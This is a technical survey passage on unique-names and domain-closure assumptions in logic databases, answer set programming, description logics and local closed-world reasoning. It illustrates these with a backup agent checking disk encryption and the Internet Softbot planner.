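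The method is sound, but it can miss answers to queries that contain "or" or "there exists", because a database can entail a disjunction without entailing either half. For example, every supplier is an answer to "which suppliers supply p3 or do not supply p3?", but the method returns only w because it cannot prove either half for A or B.

Another of Reiter's examples has the same form as a more practical question, one the backup agent might well ask. Suppose the payroll data is on two different disks, D1 and D2. The agent then receives an alert that disk E has failed, where E may be another name for D1 or D2. Does a copy of the payroll data survive on some other disk?

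∃y (disk(y) ∧ holds(payroll, y) ∧ y ≠ E)

The answer is yes, because E cannot be both D1 and D2. But the method returns a disk only if it can prove that that particular disk qualifies. It can prove neither D1 ≠ E nor D2 ≠ E, so it returns nothing. An agent that reads this empty result as "no" will raise a false alarm.

Reiter proved that the method is complete for two kinds of query. One is the universal conjunctive query, which consists of "for all" quantifiers followed by a conjunction of atoms and negated atoms. Such a query contains neither of the two constructions that cause the method to miss answers, so completeness follows immediately.

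Positive queries take more work because they contain "or" and "there exists" (Reiter's definition also allows "for all" over a listed type). The proof uses the lists of members to turn quantifiers into finite conjunctions and disjunctions, then uses the table axioms to turn each atom into equations. It must then determine whether the equality axioms entail a disjunction of conjunctions of equations. These axioms are Horn clauses, and a Horn theory entails such a disjunction only if it entails one of the disjuncts, so the program can check each disjunct separately. The result does not cover the payroll query, which contains an inequality.

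The method is also complete for any query if the database has an inequality for every pair of constants, which means that it has no nulls.

### What survives when names merge

There is a more general reason why positive queries are safe. Take a structure in which D1 and D2 denote different elements, and merge those elements into one that has every property either of them had. The map from the old elements to the new ones is a homomorphism. In general, a homomorphism from a structure M to a structure N is a function h between their domains that meets two conditions:

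1. If a constant denotes e in M, it denotes h(e) in N.
2. If a predicate is true of e₁, …, eₙ in M, it is true of h(e₁), …, h(eₙ) in N.

Any positive query that is true in M is also true in N. The second condition guarantees this for atoms, and the property carries over to queries joined with "and" or "or". If "there exists x such that φ(x)" is true in M because of some element e, then h(e) makes it true in N.

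Let M have one element for each name and only the recorded facts. M has a homomorphism to every model of those facts, including models with aliases or unnamed objects. A program can therefore treat all names as denoting different objects, evaluate a positive query in M, and rely on a positive answer. Database researchers call this naive evaluation when the names include nulls. *Universal (and Existential) Nulls* (2018) uses the same kind of argument to prove that naive evaluation is correct for positive queries, provided that answers containing nulls are discarded.

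Other constructions are not safe:

- **Inequality.** Two different elements of M can become the same element of N, so x ≠ y can change from true to false.
- **Counting.** "At least two disks hold a copy" contains an inequality and can become false. "At most one disk holds a copy" can become true.
- **Negation.** A homomorphism preserves true atoms but not false ones. An element that lacks a property can merge with one that has it.

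Statements with "for all" are an intermediate case. If every disk on a list has some positive property, this remains true when two names on the list turn out to denote the same disk, because merging creates no new objects. It can become false if there is another disk without a name.

The agent's goal that two distinct disks hold a copy fails because it includes an inequality. Without the inequality, the goal would remain true however the names were merged, but it would mean only that some disk holds a copy, because x and y could be the same disk. No amount of positive evidence about D1 and D2 can establish the goal. The agent needs either D1 ≠ D2 or a property that one disk has and the other provably lacks. A record that D1 is in Vienna and D2 is not would be enough.

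### Answer set programming without unique names

Reiter's method returns answers but doesn't list the possible situations behind them, as answer set programming can. A solver looks for stable models, which are roughly sets of atoms that satisfy the program's rules and contain only atoms that the rules support. But existing solvers produce only Herbrand interpretations, in which two different constants never name the same object.

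In *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models*, Lifschitz, Pichotta and Yang (2012) keep domain closure and drop unique names. With unique names, the earlier log entry, encrypted(D1) ∨ encrypted(D2), has two minimal models, one for each disk. If D1 and D2 may be aliases, there is a third, in which both atoms are true because both names refer to the same disk. This model is minimal because that disk is the only encrypted object, and the log entry would be false if it were not encrypted.

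To get such models from an ordinary solver, Lifschitz, Pichotta and Yang replace the equality sign with a new predicate, Eq. They add rules that make Eq reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and rules that let aliases share their properties:

encrypted(x) ∧ Eq(x, y) → encrypted(y).

They also add Eq(x, y) ∨ ¬Eq(x, y). In answer set programming, this formula lets the solver choose whether Eq(x, y) holds, although in ordinary logic it is a tautology. Without it, the solver would leave out every equation that no other rule supports, so D1 and D2 would stay different by default.

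The stable models of the translated program correspond exactly, up to relabelling of objects, to those of the original program without the unique-names assumption. This depends on domain closure. A list of all true ground atoms, including equations, describes a structure completely when every object has a name, but it would leave out any unnamed object.

For a version of the supplier database, the solver finds three models, in which w is A, B, or somebody else. In the model where w is A, A also supplies p3 and w supplies p1. An earlier translation, by Bonnie Traylor and Michael Gelfond in 1994, gives two answer sets for the same database. These sets leave some atoms undecided and do not correspond one to one with the models of Reiter's theory.

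The list of possibilities grows quickly. Adding a second unknown supplier raises the number of ways to identify the suppliers from three to ten. Ten names with no inequalities between them can be grouped into objects in 115,975 ways.

### Description logics and OWL

Description logics are used to define classes of objects and the relations between them, called roles. A knowledge base combines general axioms ("every server has a disk") with facts about named individuals. Some early systems assumed unique names, as *Decidable Reasoning in Terminological Knowledge Representation Systems* does. The web ontology language OWL, whose standard versions build on description logics, does not assume unique names. Instead, people can state that two names denote the same individual (sameAs) or different ones (differentFrom). This suits the web, where two sites may describe the same person or product under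 different identifiers.

*Reasoning with Individuals for the Description Logic SHIQ* drops the general assumption that different names denote different objects, and instead allows explicit inequalities between chosen pairs of names. This loses no expressive power because, as the paper notes, adding an inequality for every pair is equivalent to assuming unique names.

One reason not to build in the unique name assumption, given by Tobies (2001) in *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation*, is that it can make satisfiability depend on how many names exist. Suppose the axioms require everything to be connected to a hub and allow the hub at most three connections. The domain then has at most three objects. If different names must denote different objects, the axioms are satisfiable with three names in the vocabulary but contradictory with four, even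 if no fact mentions the fourth name. *The Complexity of Reasoning with Cardinality Restrictions and Nominals* (2011) calls this dependency counter-intuitive because nothing in the axioms shows it. Without unique names, the axioms remain satisfiable because the fourth name can be another name for an object already named.

Unique names make it trivial to show that two individuals are different. Without them, a program may have to find a class that provably contains one individual and provably excludes the other. Lukácsy and Szeredi (2009), in *Efficient Description Logic Reasoning in Prolog*, point out that this search can involve reading all the facts about all individuals. Their system, DLog, compiles the axioms into a program in advance and fetches only the data that a query needs, so the data can stay in an external database. They keep unique names because DLog would otherwise lose this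 selective access.

### The cost of merging in DL-Lite

Artale, Calvanese and colleagues (2014), in *The DL-Lite Family and Relations*, measured the cost of dropping unique names for DL-Lite, a group of description logics designed for large databases. In the simplest of these logics, a program can combine the axioms and the query into one first-order query, which an ordinary database system can run. The data complexity is then in the class AC⁰. (Data complexity measures how the work grows with the facts while the axioms and query stay fixed.)

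The table gives the data complexity of checking whether a named object belongs to a class. It covers axioms without disjunction, in which role hierarchies do not interact freely with counting.

| What the knowledge base can contain | With unique names | Without unique names |
|---|---|---|
| No counting | in AC⁰ | in AC⁰ |
| No counting, but equations between names | not applicable | LogSpace-complete |
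| Functional roles ("at most one") | in AC⁰ | P-complete |
| Arbitrary number restrictions | in AC⁰ | coNP-complete |

Dropping unique names changes nothing if there is no counting and there are no equations. Artale and colleagues prove this for positive queries. They take any model with aliases, where several names denote the same element, and build another in which each name has its own copy of the element it denoted before. The new structure is still a model, and mapping each copy back to its original is a homomorphism. A positive query that is true in all models with unique names is therefore also true in the model with aliases.

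Equations raise the complexity because they form chains. If the facts include D1 = D2, D2 = D3 and so on, deciding whether D1 is D50 means following a path of unknown length, which no fixed first-order query can do for every set of facts. Explicit inequalities do not raise the complexity.

With functional roles, merging two names can force others to merge. If each disk has at most one controller, and the facts list both K1 and K2 as controllers of D1, then K1 and K2 are the same controller. With unique names, these facts would be contradictory. If each controller has at most one power supply, their power supplies are also the same, and so on.

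Artale and colleagues show that such chains can carry out general rule-based inference. They encode a rule "if a and b, then c" with names a, b and c, two further names f and g, and functional roles P and Q. P leads from a to f and from b to g, while Q leads from f to a and from g to c. If a and b denote the same object, so do f and g, because P is functional. Then a and c also denote the same object, because Q is functional. If a name counts as true when it denotes one particular object, c is true whenever a and b are.

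A limit larger than one leaves a choice about which names to merge. Suppose a server has at most two disks, but the facts list D1, D2 and D3 as its disks. At least two of these names must denote the same disk, and there are three possible pairs. Merging one pair rather than another can affect which names can be merged elsewhere.

The hardness proof uses such choices to encode a logic puzzle in which each clause has three variables and exactly one of them must be true. For each clause, an object is linked to four names, one for each variable and a fourth called t, but it may be linked to at most three objects. Other axioms make the three variable names denote different objects, so t must be an alias of exactly one of them, and that variable counts as true. Any consistent way of merging the names therefore solves the puzzle, which is NP-complete.

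A program that assumes unique names avoids all this work. For the server with three listed disks, it counts three where two are allowed and reports a contradiction, which is a mistake if two of the labels refer to the same disk.

### Queries with inequality

The complexity results above concern class membership and positive queries. Unique names have the opposite effect on queries with an inequality. Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2025), in *On the entailment problem for DL-Lite_core ontologies and conjunctive queries with negation*, study "there exists" queries that, like the agent's goal, join atoms and inequalities with "and". Without unique names, they argue, no knowledge base in the simplest DL-Lite logic entails such a query, because a structure with one object, of which every atom is true, is always a model. With unique names, no algorithm can decide in general whether such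 a knowledge base entails the query.

The one-object argument works if the knowledge base has only positive facts and axioms, but many versions of DL-Lite, including the one that Artale and colleagues study, also allow disjoint classes. If D1 is a tape drive, D2 is a solid-state drive and nothing is both, then D1 and D2 are different objects, so the single-object structure is not a model.

Combining queries with "or" can also make an inequality useful without unique names. Suppose the agent knows that D1 is mounted at path 1, D2 is mounted at path 2, and both hold a copy. Then it can conclude:

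two distinct disks hold a copy, **or** one disk is mounted at both paths.

The left side is true if D1 and D2 are different disks, and the right side is true if they are the same disk. The facts entail neither side alone.

Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja use this trade-off to prove that the problem is undecidable for such combined queries, with or without unique names. They start from the undecidable problem of whether a given set of rules for replacing one string of letters with another can turn one word into a second word. They represent a word as a path, with each letter as a link. One part of the query detects a violation of the rules, where two paths that should end at the same object end at different ones. The other part checks whether the paths for the two given words can meet. Merging objects removes violations but makes the paths more likely to meet, so aliases cannot make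 the whole query false.

### Query answering with equality rules

Tsamoura and Motik (2024), in *Goal-Driven Query Answering over First- and Second-Order Dependencies with Equality*, work without unique names and let rules derive equations. For the backup agent, such a rule might be that two disks with the same serial number are one disk:

serial(x, s) ∧ serial(y, s) → x = y.

Suppose D1 and D2 are both recorded with serial number 77, and a rule says that objects with the same serial number are identical. In ordinary logic, the rule and the facts entail D1 = D2. A conventional database would treat equating the two constants as a contradiction.

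The usual way to answer queries under such rules is a procedure called the chase. It starts with the recorded facts and applies the rules repeatedly. When a rule requires an object that is missing, the chase adds a null. When a rule yields an equation, the chase replaces one name with the other everywhere, which may make further rules apply. If the procedure ends without a contradiction, the result is a universal model, which has a homomorphism to every model of the facts and rules. A positive query can then be evaluated in this model alone.

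The full chase derives many facts that are irrelevant to a given query, but equality makes it hard to tell which ones can be skipped. Suppose the agent asks whether D2 is encrypted, and only encrypted(D1) is on record. The answer depends on serial numbers, which the query does not mention, because they show that D1 and D2 are the same disk.

Tsamoura and Motik therefore treat equality as an ordinary predicate with explicit axioms while they analyse the rules. This lets them trace which equations can contribute to the query. They remove irrelevant rules and restrict the others to facts that might matter. Running the chase with the explicit axioms would be slow, because it would copy every fact for every alias. For example, a relation between two objects with ten names each would need a hundred copies. So they run the final program with the usual replacement of names. In their experiments,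 this approach could be orders of magnitude faster than computing the full universal model.

A user can query the equality predicate to check whether unique names hold in the result. If it contains D1 = D2, the agent has one backup. If it does not, the rules do not require D1 and D2 to be the same disk. They are then separate elements of the universal model, so the goal of two distinct copies is true in that model. However, the facts and rules entail the goal only if they rule out every model in which D1 and D2 are the same disk.

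## Unnamed objects and negation as failure (1987–2008)

The method in *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models* allows aliases in answer set programs, but every object still needs a name. This requirement matters more when a program draws conclusions from missing information. Suppose the backup agent uses the rule

unscanned(x) ← not scanned(x),

which makes x unscanned if the program does not derive scanned(x). A solver grounds the rule over the names it has. If there is a scan on record for each of them, it concludes that nothing is unscanned, however many other disks exist.

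The "not" in this rule is negation as failure, which Clark defined through a proof search. In 1988, Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz gave a definition that does not depend on a search. Under their definition, a set M of ground atoms is a stable model, or answer set, of a program if it passes the following test:

1. Replace the variables in the rules with names, in every possible way.
2. Delete each rule that has a condition "not A" for some atom A in M.
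3. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
4. Collect all the atoms that these rules derive. M passes if the collection is exactly M.

A program without "not" has only one answer set, its least Herbrand model, which contains the ground atoms that the program entails.

### The universal query problem

Even in programs without "not", domain closure can make formulas true in the least Herbrand model that the program does not entail in ordinary logic. For example, if a program consists of the single fact p(a), its only ground term is a, so ∀x p(x) is true in its least Herbrand model {p(a)}.

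Apt and Bol (1994) explain in *Logic Programming and Negation* that, as a result, a theorem prover for Horn clauses given the query p(x) returns x = a but never p(x) itself, which would mean that everything has p. It finds every answer that ordinary logic entails but misses some that are true in the least Herbrand model.

Teodor Przymusinski called this the universal query problem, and in *On the declarative and procedural semantics of logic programs* (1989) he pointed it out in several existing semantics, including Clark's completion. There are two main ways to avoid it.

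One solution is to add names. Kenneth Kunen assumed that all programs and queries share a "universal" language with infinitely many terms. Kenneth Ross, who wrote *The Well-Founded Semantics for General Logic Programs* (1991) with Allen Van Gelder and John Schlipf, gets a similar effect by adding one clause, such as dummy(f(c)), whose symbols occur nowhere else. The clause is irrelevant to every query about the original program, but it adds the terms c, f(c), f(f(c)) and so on to the Herbrand universe. Because p does not hold for most of these terms, ∀x p(x) becomes false.

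The other way is to consider all models of a program, not just Herbrand models. Kunen, in *Negation in Logic Programming* (1987), and Przymusinski did this.

### How many spare names are enough

In *On definite program answers and least Herbrand models*, Drabent (2016) studies when the least Herbrand model agrees with ordinary entailment, for programs without "not" and queries that are conjunctions of atoms. The two always agree on ground queries. They also agree on a query with variables if there is one unused constant for each variable.

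To see why, suppose that p(x) is true in the least Herbrand model for every x, and that the constant c occurs in neither the program nor the query. Then p(c) is true in the model, so the program entails p(c). The program contains no information about c, so c could denote any object. The program therefore entails ∀x p(x).

A query with two variables can need two spare constants. Let the program be p(x, x), meaning everything is related to itself. If c is the only constant, the least Herbrand model is {p(c, c)}, so p(x, y) is true for every x and y, which does not follow from the program. Adding a second constant d corrects this error because p(c, d) is false. Michael Maher showed in 1988 that infinitely many constants are enough for all queries to a finite program.

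Maher also stated, without proof, that one unused function symbol has the same effect. This is harder to prove, because terms built with the same function symbol cannot denote objects independently. If f(a) and f(f(a)) denote the same object, so does f(f(f(a))). In a language with equality, the corresponding step fails because a = b entails f(a) = f(b), but not that any two objects are equal.

Drabent proves the claim for programs without equality by looking at how a prover finds answers. Every correct answer is an instance of one the prover computes, and the prover uses only symbols from the program and the query. Any term in a correct answer that begins with another symbol must therefore have taken the place of a variable.

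He applies the same reasoning to a textbook program for colouring maps, which takes the names of the colours as input and contains none itself. Whatever it derives about red and green, it also derives about any other pair of terms, even red and red. The program can therefore give neighbouring countries the same colour if the user lists a colour twice, so its answers are guaranteed to be correct only when the listed colours are all different.

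These results do not extend to the backup agent's constraint, ∀x (disk(x) → encrypted(x)), because it is not a conjunction of atoms. A spare constant is not a disk in the least Herbrand model, just as D3 was not before anyone recorded it as one, so the constraint is still true there. Adding a spare constant therefore corrects the conclusion that everything is encrypted, but not the conclusion that every disk is encrypted.

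Spare names can also create a false alarm. Apt and Bol add the rule q ← not p(x) to the fact p(a) and ask whether q should be true. If a is the only name, q is false. In the universal language, q is true because there are other names, and none of them provably has p. In the backup example, the rule

alarm ← not encrypted(x)

would set off an alarm because of a constant that no disk bears. Adding the condition disk(x) prevents this, but then the rule cannot detect an unregistered disk.

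If we consider all models of p(a), neither ∀x p(x) nor its negation follows, which is the more accurate result. Apt and Bol still choose the universal language because it makes their theorems simpler to state. They leave the question about q open.

### Adding k constants

Heymans, Van Nieuwenborgh and Vermeir, in *Open Answer Set Programming with Guarded Programs*, show how the same dependence on names affects the design of a database. Their example is the program

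p(x) ← not q(x)

q(a).

If a is the only name, the grounded rule is p(a) ← not q(a). The fact q(a) is in every answer set, so the test deletes this rule. The only answer set is therefore {q(a)}, in which p is true of nothing.

Adding a constant b gives the rule a second instance, p(b) ← not q(b). No rule derives q(b), so the test removes the "not" condition and p(b) follows. The answer set is {q(a), p(b)}.

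If q means "scanned" and p means "unscanned", a designer may want to check whether the rules ever allow the class of unscanned disks to have members, perhaps before anyone has entered any data. With the single constant a, a solver reports that the class must be empty, but only because nobody has mentioned a second disk yet.

In *Knowledge representation, reasoning and declarative problem solving with Answer sets*, Baral names two ways a program can withstand a change of vocabulary. A program is language independent if its answer sets do not depend on the vocabulary. It is language tolerant if enlarging the vocabulary preserves the program's meaning in the original vocabulary. The program for p and q is not language independent, since adding the name b adds p(b) to its answer set. But it is language tolerant, since p(a) stays false and q(a) stays true. The version with q ← not p(x) is neither,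 because a new name changes the truth value of q, which was in the original vocabulary.

In 1993, Gelfond and Halina Przymusinska proposed to add extra constants on purpose. A k-belief set of a program is an answer set of the same program with k new constants. For the example above, k = 1 is enough to make p true of something. Other programs need more. Given the fact q(a), the rule

r ← not q(x), not q(y), x ≠ y

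derives r only if there are two objects besides a.

If k is fixed and the program has no function symbols, the grounding is finite and a solver can check every case. The difficulty is choosing k. Trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find a suitable number if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends. Schlipf proved in 1993 that reasoning with k-belief sets is undecidable.

### Open answer sets

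Heymans and colleagues remove the number k altogether. An open answer set is a pair (U, M). The universe U is any non-empty countable set that contains the program's constants, and M is an answer set of the program grounded over U. If e is an object other than a, the program for p and q has the open answer set

({a, e}, {q(a), p(e)}).

The program has no constant for e, so e is unnamed. The constants still stand for themselves, so a and b cannot name the same object. Like Clark's equality theory, open answer sets drop domain closure and keep unique names, whereas *Relational Theories* does the reverse.

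A predicate is satisfiable if it is true of something in at least one open answer set. For the backup agent, take the six facts and the rule

violation(x) ← disk(x), not encrypted(x).

An open universe alone does not make "violation" satisfiable. In the universe {D1, D2, e}, no rule derives disk(e), so e is not a disk. The agent also needs what Heymans and colleagues call a free rule:

disk(x) ∨ not disk(x) ←

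This rule allows an answer set to include or omit disk(x) for any object x. One open answer set now contains disk(e) and violation(e), and so represents the unregistered, unencrypted disk.

Free rules let the agent choose which predicates to leave open. With a free rule for "disk" only, every unregistered disk e counts as unencrypted, because no rule derives encrypted(e). If the agent adds a free rule for "encrypted", e is encrypted in some open answer sets and unencrypted in others. The agent can still keep holds_copy closed if it trusts its list of copies.

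U can also be infinite, which k-belief sets do not allow. The following program about files needs this:

- from(x, y) ∨ not from(x, y) ←
- has_source(x) ← from(x, y)
- ← not has_source(x)
- ← from(x, x)
- ← from(x, y), from(y, z), not from(x, z)

A rule with nothing on the left forbids whatever is on the right. So each file comes from some file, no file comes from itself, and if x comes from y and y from z, then x comes from z. In a finite universe, tracing a file from source to source eventually leads to a file already seen. By the last rule, that file comes from itself, which the program forbids, so the program has no k-belief set for any k. But if U is the set of natural numbers and from(m, n) is true whenever m is less than n, the program has an open answer set.

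An infinite U gives the rules more objects to apply to, but each atom in M still has a finite derivation.

This generality has a cost: no algorithm can decide, for every program and predicate, whether the predicate is satisfiable.

### Guarded rules

Heymans and colleagues recover decidability by restricting the form of the rules. A rule is guarded if a single positive atom on its right side contains all the variables in the rule. It is loosely guarded if any two of its variables occur together in at least one positive atom on that side. Free rules do not need guards. A rule with only one variable can always be guarded by adding x = x, which does not change its meaning.

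| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| violation(x) ← disk(x), not encrypted(x) | Guarded by disk(x) |
| exposed(x) ← copied_to(x, y), not encrypted(y) | Guarded by copied_to(x, y) |
| cluster(x) ← copied_to(x, y), copied_to(x, z), linked(y, z) | Loosely guarded by the three atoms together |
| redundant ← holds_copy(x), holds_copy(y), x ≠ y | Unguarded, since no positive atom contains both x and y |
| ← from(x, y), from(y, z), not from(x, z) | Unguarded, since x and z occur together only under "not" |

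The agent's constraint corresponds to a guarded rule, but its goal of two distinct copies does not. (The inequality x ≠ y is short for "not x = y", so it cannot serve as a guard.) Guardedness is stricter here than the safe-range condition for database queries, under which holds_copy can restrict x and y separately. A guard has to restrict them jointly. If the agent recorded pairs of copies in a relation mirrors(x, y), the rule

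redundant ← mirrors(x, y), x ≠ y

would be guarded.

Heymans and colleagues prove that guarded programs are decidable by translating them into a logic that already has a decision procedure. Clark's completion is not enough for this translation. It turns the rule p(x) ← p(x) into p(x) ↔ p(x), which allows p to be true of any object. The answer set test excludes this because p(x) can be derived only from itself.

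The translation therefore uses fixed point logic, which extends first-order logic with a way to define the smallest relation closed under given rules. One group of sentences requires every rule to be true, and another marks the rule instances that survive the deletion step of the answer set test. A further sentence allows an atom to be true only if it belongs to the smallest set that the surviving instances generate. Together with inequalities between the program's constants, these sentences have models that correspond to the program's open answer sets.

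For guarded programs, the translation produces formulas in guarded fixed point logic. Guarded first-order formulas have the tree model property, which means that any formula with a model also has one shaped like a tree. Roughly, a guarded rule can only concern objects that some atom already links, so we can unfold a model into small groups of linked objects that branch outwards. An algorithm can then use an automaton to check for such a tree instead of searching through all possible structures. Without guards, a program can require links between distant branches, which makes this unfolding impossible.

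A logic can be decidable even if some of its sentences have only infinite models. One sentence of guarded fixed point logic requires at least one link, requires the end of each link to be the start of another, and forbids any infinite chain of links leading back from an object. The last condition rules out loops, so the sentence has only infinite models. An algorithm can still decide whether any given sentence of this logic has a model, although no finite number of extra constants would be enough to build a model of this one.

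Heymans and colleagues show that satisfiability is 2-EXPTIME-complete for guarded and loosely guarded programs. Problems in this class can be solved in time doubly exponential in the size of the input, roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which for n = 10 is a number with 309 digits. Completeness means that deciding satisfiability for these programs is among the hardest problems in the class, so every algorithm for it takes doubly exponential time on some inputs. Many programs may be much easier to check.

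This expensive check can provide a guarantee that a closed inventory cannot. Suppose the agent's software encrypts every disk when it mounts it, and only mounted disks count as disks:

- mounted(x) ∨ not mounted(x) ←
- disk(x) ← mounted(x)
- encrypted(x) ← mounted(x)
- violation(x) ← disk(x), not encrypted(x)

In this program, disk(x) follows only from mounted(x), which also gives encrypted(x). So "violation" is unsatisfiable over every universe, finite or infinite, and the constraint holds even for disks that nobody has named. This guarantee depends on the rules being correct, and the rule for "disk" is wrong if a technician can mount a disk without this software.

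### Closing a program with guards

Guards can also bring domain closure back. Heymans and colleagues introduce a new predicate g, state g(a, b) for every pair of constants a and b, and add g(x, y) as a condition for every pair of variables in a rule. The variables can then stand only for named objects. The earlier example becomes

p(x) ← g(x, x), not q(x)

q(a)

g(a, a).

In the universe {a, e}, the program does not derive g(e, e), so it does not derive p(e). Apart from the atoms for g, its answer sets over the program's constants are exactly those of ordinary answer set programming. The new program is always loosely guarded, so this method translates ordinary answer set programs into a decidable open language. The translation needs a fact for each ordered pair of constants, or a million facts for a thousand constants.

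Here domain closure is a condition written into the rules instead of a convention of the solver. A programmer can include the condition in some rules and omit it from others, treating part of the program as a complete list of objects and leaving the rest open.

### All critical devices

Rules often need a condition about all objects of some kind. In Heymans and colleagues' example, a system is OK if all critical devices are working:

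ok ← ∀x (critical(x) ⇒ work(x)).

If the critical devices are y1 and y2, an engineer could instead write

ok ← work(y1), work(y2).

Both rules give the same result for these two devices. If somebody adds y3 to the critical devices and y3 is not working, the quantified rule no longer derives "ok", but the rule with the fixed list still does. The engineer has to rewrite that rule, and may have trouble finding it because neither the word "critical" nor anything else marks it as a rule about critical devices.

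To evaluate the quantified rule, a solver replaces its condition with one work(x) atom for each critical device in the answer set under test. With y3 on the list, this gives

ok ← work(y1), work(y2), work(y3).

The expansion is infinite when there are infinitely many critical devices. Adding such conditions to guarded programs does not raise the complexity class if the conditions are also guarded, as critical(x) guards work(x) here.

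The quantified rule alone does not detect a critical device missing from the records. If only facts derive critical(x), an unnamed device e is never critical, and "ok" is true in every open answer set as long as the registered devices work. With a free rule for "critical", some open answer sets contain critical(e) but neither work(e) nor "ok". An agent that accepts "ok" only if it is true in all open answer sets will then not accept it until it has grounds to rule out such a device.

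A fixed list does better than a quantified condition when records disappear. Suppose the agent loses both the register of critical devices and the reports that they are working. Without a free rule for "critical", no device counts as critical, so the quantified condition is vacuously true and the agent derives "ok". With the fixed list, the agent does not derive "ok", because it still needs work(y1) and work(y2) and can no longer derive them.

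## Software agents that must know when a list is complete (1992–1997)

An agent can sometimes rule out unregistered objects by checking its environment. On a Unix computer, one command lists every file in a directory, so a file missing from the output is not in that directory. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built software agents that recorded which of their lists were complete and updated that record as files were added or removed.

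### Goals about all files

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the Internet Softbot ("software robot"), which carried out requests by typing commands into a Unix shell and using the early web. It could copy files, send mail and look people up in online directories. Its goals could contain "and", "or", "not", "there exists" and "for all".

One sample request is to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). The softbot may know of only one Mitchell there, but it can't infer that there are no others, because it knows of so few people on the internet. It therefore runs the command "finger mitchell@cmu.edu", which finds all the Mitchells at CMU, and asks the user to choose if there are several. It also records that it now knows of every Mitchell at CMU.

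Earlier planners handled "for all" by grounding. Suppose the goal is to print every file in the directory /papers, and the planner knows of two files there, a.dvi and b.dvi. It replaces the goal with

printed(a.dvi) ∧ printed(b.dvi).

Under domain closure, the two goals are equivalent. But if /papers contains a third file that the planner has no record of, the planner prints only the other two and reports success.

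An agent that makes no closure assumptions avoids this error but cannot prove that it has achieved the goal. However many files it prints, its facts still have a model in which /papers contains another file that it has not printed.

### Local closed-world statements

To get around this, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, gave the softbot a planner called XII, for "eXecution and Incomplete Information". XII keeps one database of ground atoms, each marked true or false, and another of local closed-world statements, which record where the first database is complete.

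The statement LCW(φ) means that for every way of replacing the variables in φ with names, if the resulting sentence is true in the world, then the fact database contains it. For example, suppose the softbot runs the command "ls -a" on the directory /tex and gets back two names. (The option -a includes hidden files, which a plain "ls" leaves out.) It then records

in(paper.tex, /tex), in(proofs.tex, /tex), LCW(in(f, /tex)).

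To check whether the file foo is in /tex, XII first searches its facts for in(foo, /tex). The atom isn't there, but the local closed-world statement covers it, so the answer is "false". If the softbot has never listed a directory, the answer to the same question about that directory is "unknown". A single statement thus replaces infinitely many negative facts, one for each name that is not in /tex.

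For files in /tex, the three entries amount to a completion axiom of Reiter's kind:

∀f (in(f, /tex) → f = paper.tex ∨ f = proofs.tex).

However, Reiter's axiom contains the list itself, whereas LCW(in(f, /tex)) refers to whatever list the database holds at the time. The softbot also has evidence for its statement, because it has run a command with exhaustive output. Golden and colleagues stress that this is not a closed-world assumption.

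Strictly, the definition covers only named files, but this causes no problem here because the listing gives a name for every file in the directory.

A statement can also cover a conjunction. LCW(in(f, /papers) ∧ length(f, n)) means that the agent knows every file in /papers and its length. XII can combine statements. If it knows all the files Smith owns and all the files in /tex, it knows all of Smith's files in /tex, because both atoms about any such file must already be in the database. The reverse does not hold, because an agent can know every postscript file in /tex without knowing what else the directory contains.

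### Checking a universal goal

Given the goal of printing every file in /papers, XII proceeds as follows:

1. It adds the subgoal of establishing LCW(in(f, /papers)).
2. It plans to run "ls -a" on /papers, and runs it.
3. It replaces the universal goal with one printing goal for each file that the command listed.
4. It plans how to print those files, and carries out the plan.

The second step has to happen during planning, because XII cannot write the rest of the plan until it has identified the files involved.

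The backup agent could check its constraint in the same way. A scan that finds every attached disk would establish LCW(disk(x)). If D1 and D2 are the only disks it finds and both are encrypted, then every disk is encrypted. If the scan cannot detect some disk, the LCW statement is false and the conclusion may be wrong.

An agent can achieve some goals without a complete list. The command "chmod g+r *" makes every file in a directory readable by the user's group, including files the agent has no record of. XII can match this "for all" effect directly to a "for all" goal. It then has to protect the result if a later step in the plan creates a new file, new.tex, while the goal must still hold. One way is to ensure that new.tex is either readable by the group or outside the directory.

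### How the agent gains and loses completeness

Take LCW(in(f, /papers) ∧ length(f, n)), which an agent needs if it has to find the longest paper. Four kinds of change matter:

| Change | Example | Effect on the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | "ls -la" lists every file in /papers with its length | Established |
| Information loss | The agent compresses a file in /papers and no longer knows its length | Lost |
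| Domain growth | A file of unknown length moves into /papers | Lost |
| Domain contraction | A file moves out of /papers | Kept |

Observing can only add local closed-world statements, while actions that change the world can add or remove them. After deleting every file in /tex, for instance, the agent knows exactly what the directory contains, whatever it knew before. A single measurement can also give complete information. Since a file has only one word count, an agent that counts the words in paper.tex can answer every question of the form "does paper.tex have c words?". XII works out these effects automatically from the descriptions of its commands, in time linear in the length of the descriptions and the number of "only one value" axioms.

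Domain growth is the case that concerns new objects. Suppose the agent moves a new file, xii.tex, into /papers without measuring it. The file has some length n, so in(xii.tex, /papers) ∧ length(xii.tex, n) is true for that n but is missing from the database. The statement about lengths is now false, and XII must drop it. Otherwise, the agent might conclude that no file in /papers is longer than the ones it has measured.

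The weaker statement LCW(in(f, /papers)) still holds, because the agent moved the file itself and recorded where it went. The agent can still list everything in the directory, and the statement about lengths holds again as soon as the agent measures xii.tex. Golden and colleagues call this repair "enlarging".

A new file can also leave the stronger kind of statement intact. Suppose the agent knows the lengths of all the postscript files in /tex, and then a file that is not postscript arrives. The formula "f is a postscript file in /tex with length n" is false of the new file for every n, so the database still contains everything it should. XII can preserve the statement deliberately by planning to make an incoming file fail one of the conditions. Golden and colleagues call this "shrinking".

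Domain contraction is harmless for a similar reason. When a file is removed from /papers, the agent still knows the lengths of all the remaining files.

If the backup agent used these rules, mounting D3 would cause less trouble than under Reiter's domain closure axiom, which the agent had to replace. LCW(disk(x)) would stay true once the agent recorded disk(D3), but the agent would lose LCW(disk(x) ∧ encrypted(x)) until it checked whether D3 was encrypted. Until then, it could not prove the constraint, but it could identify D3 as the disk to inspect.

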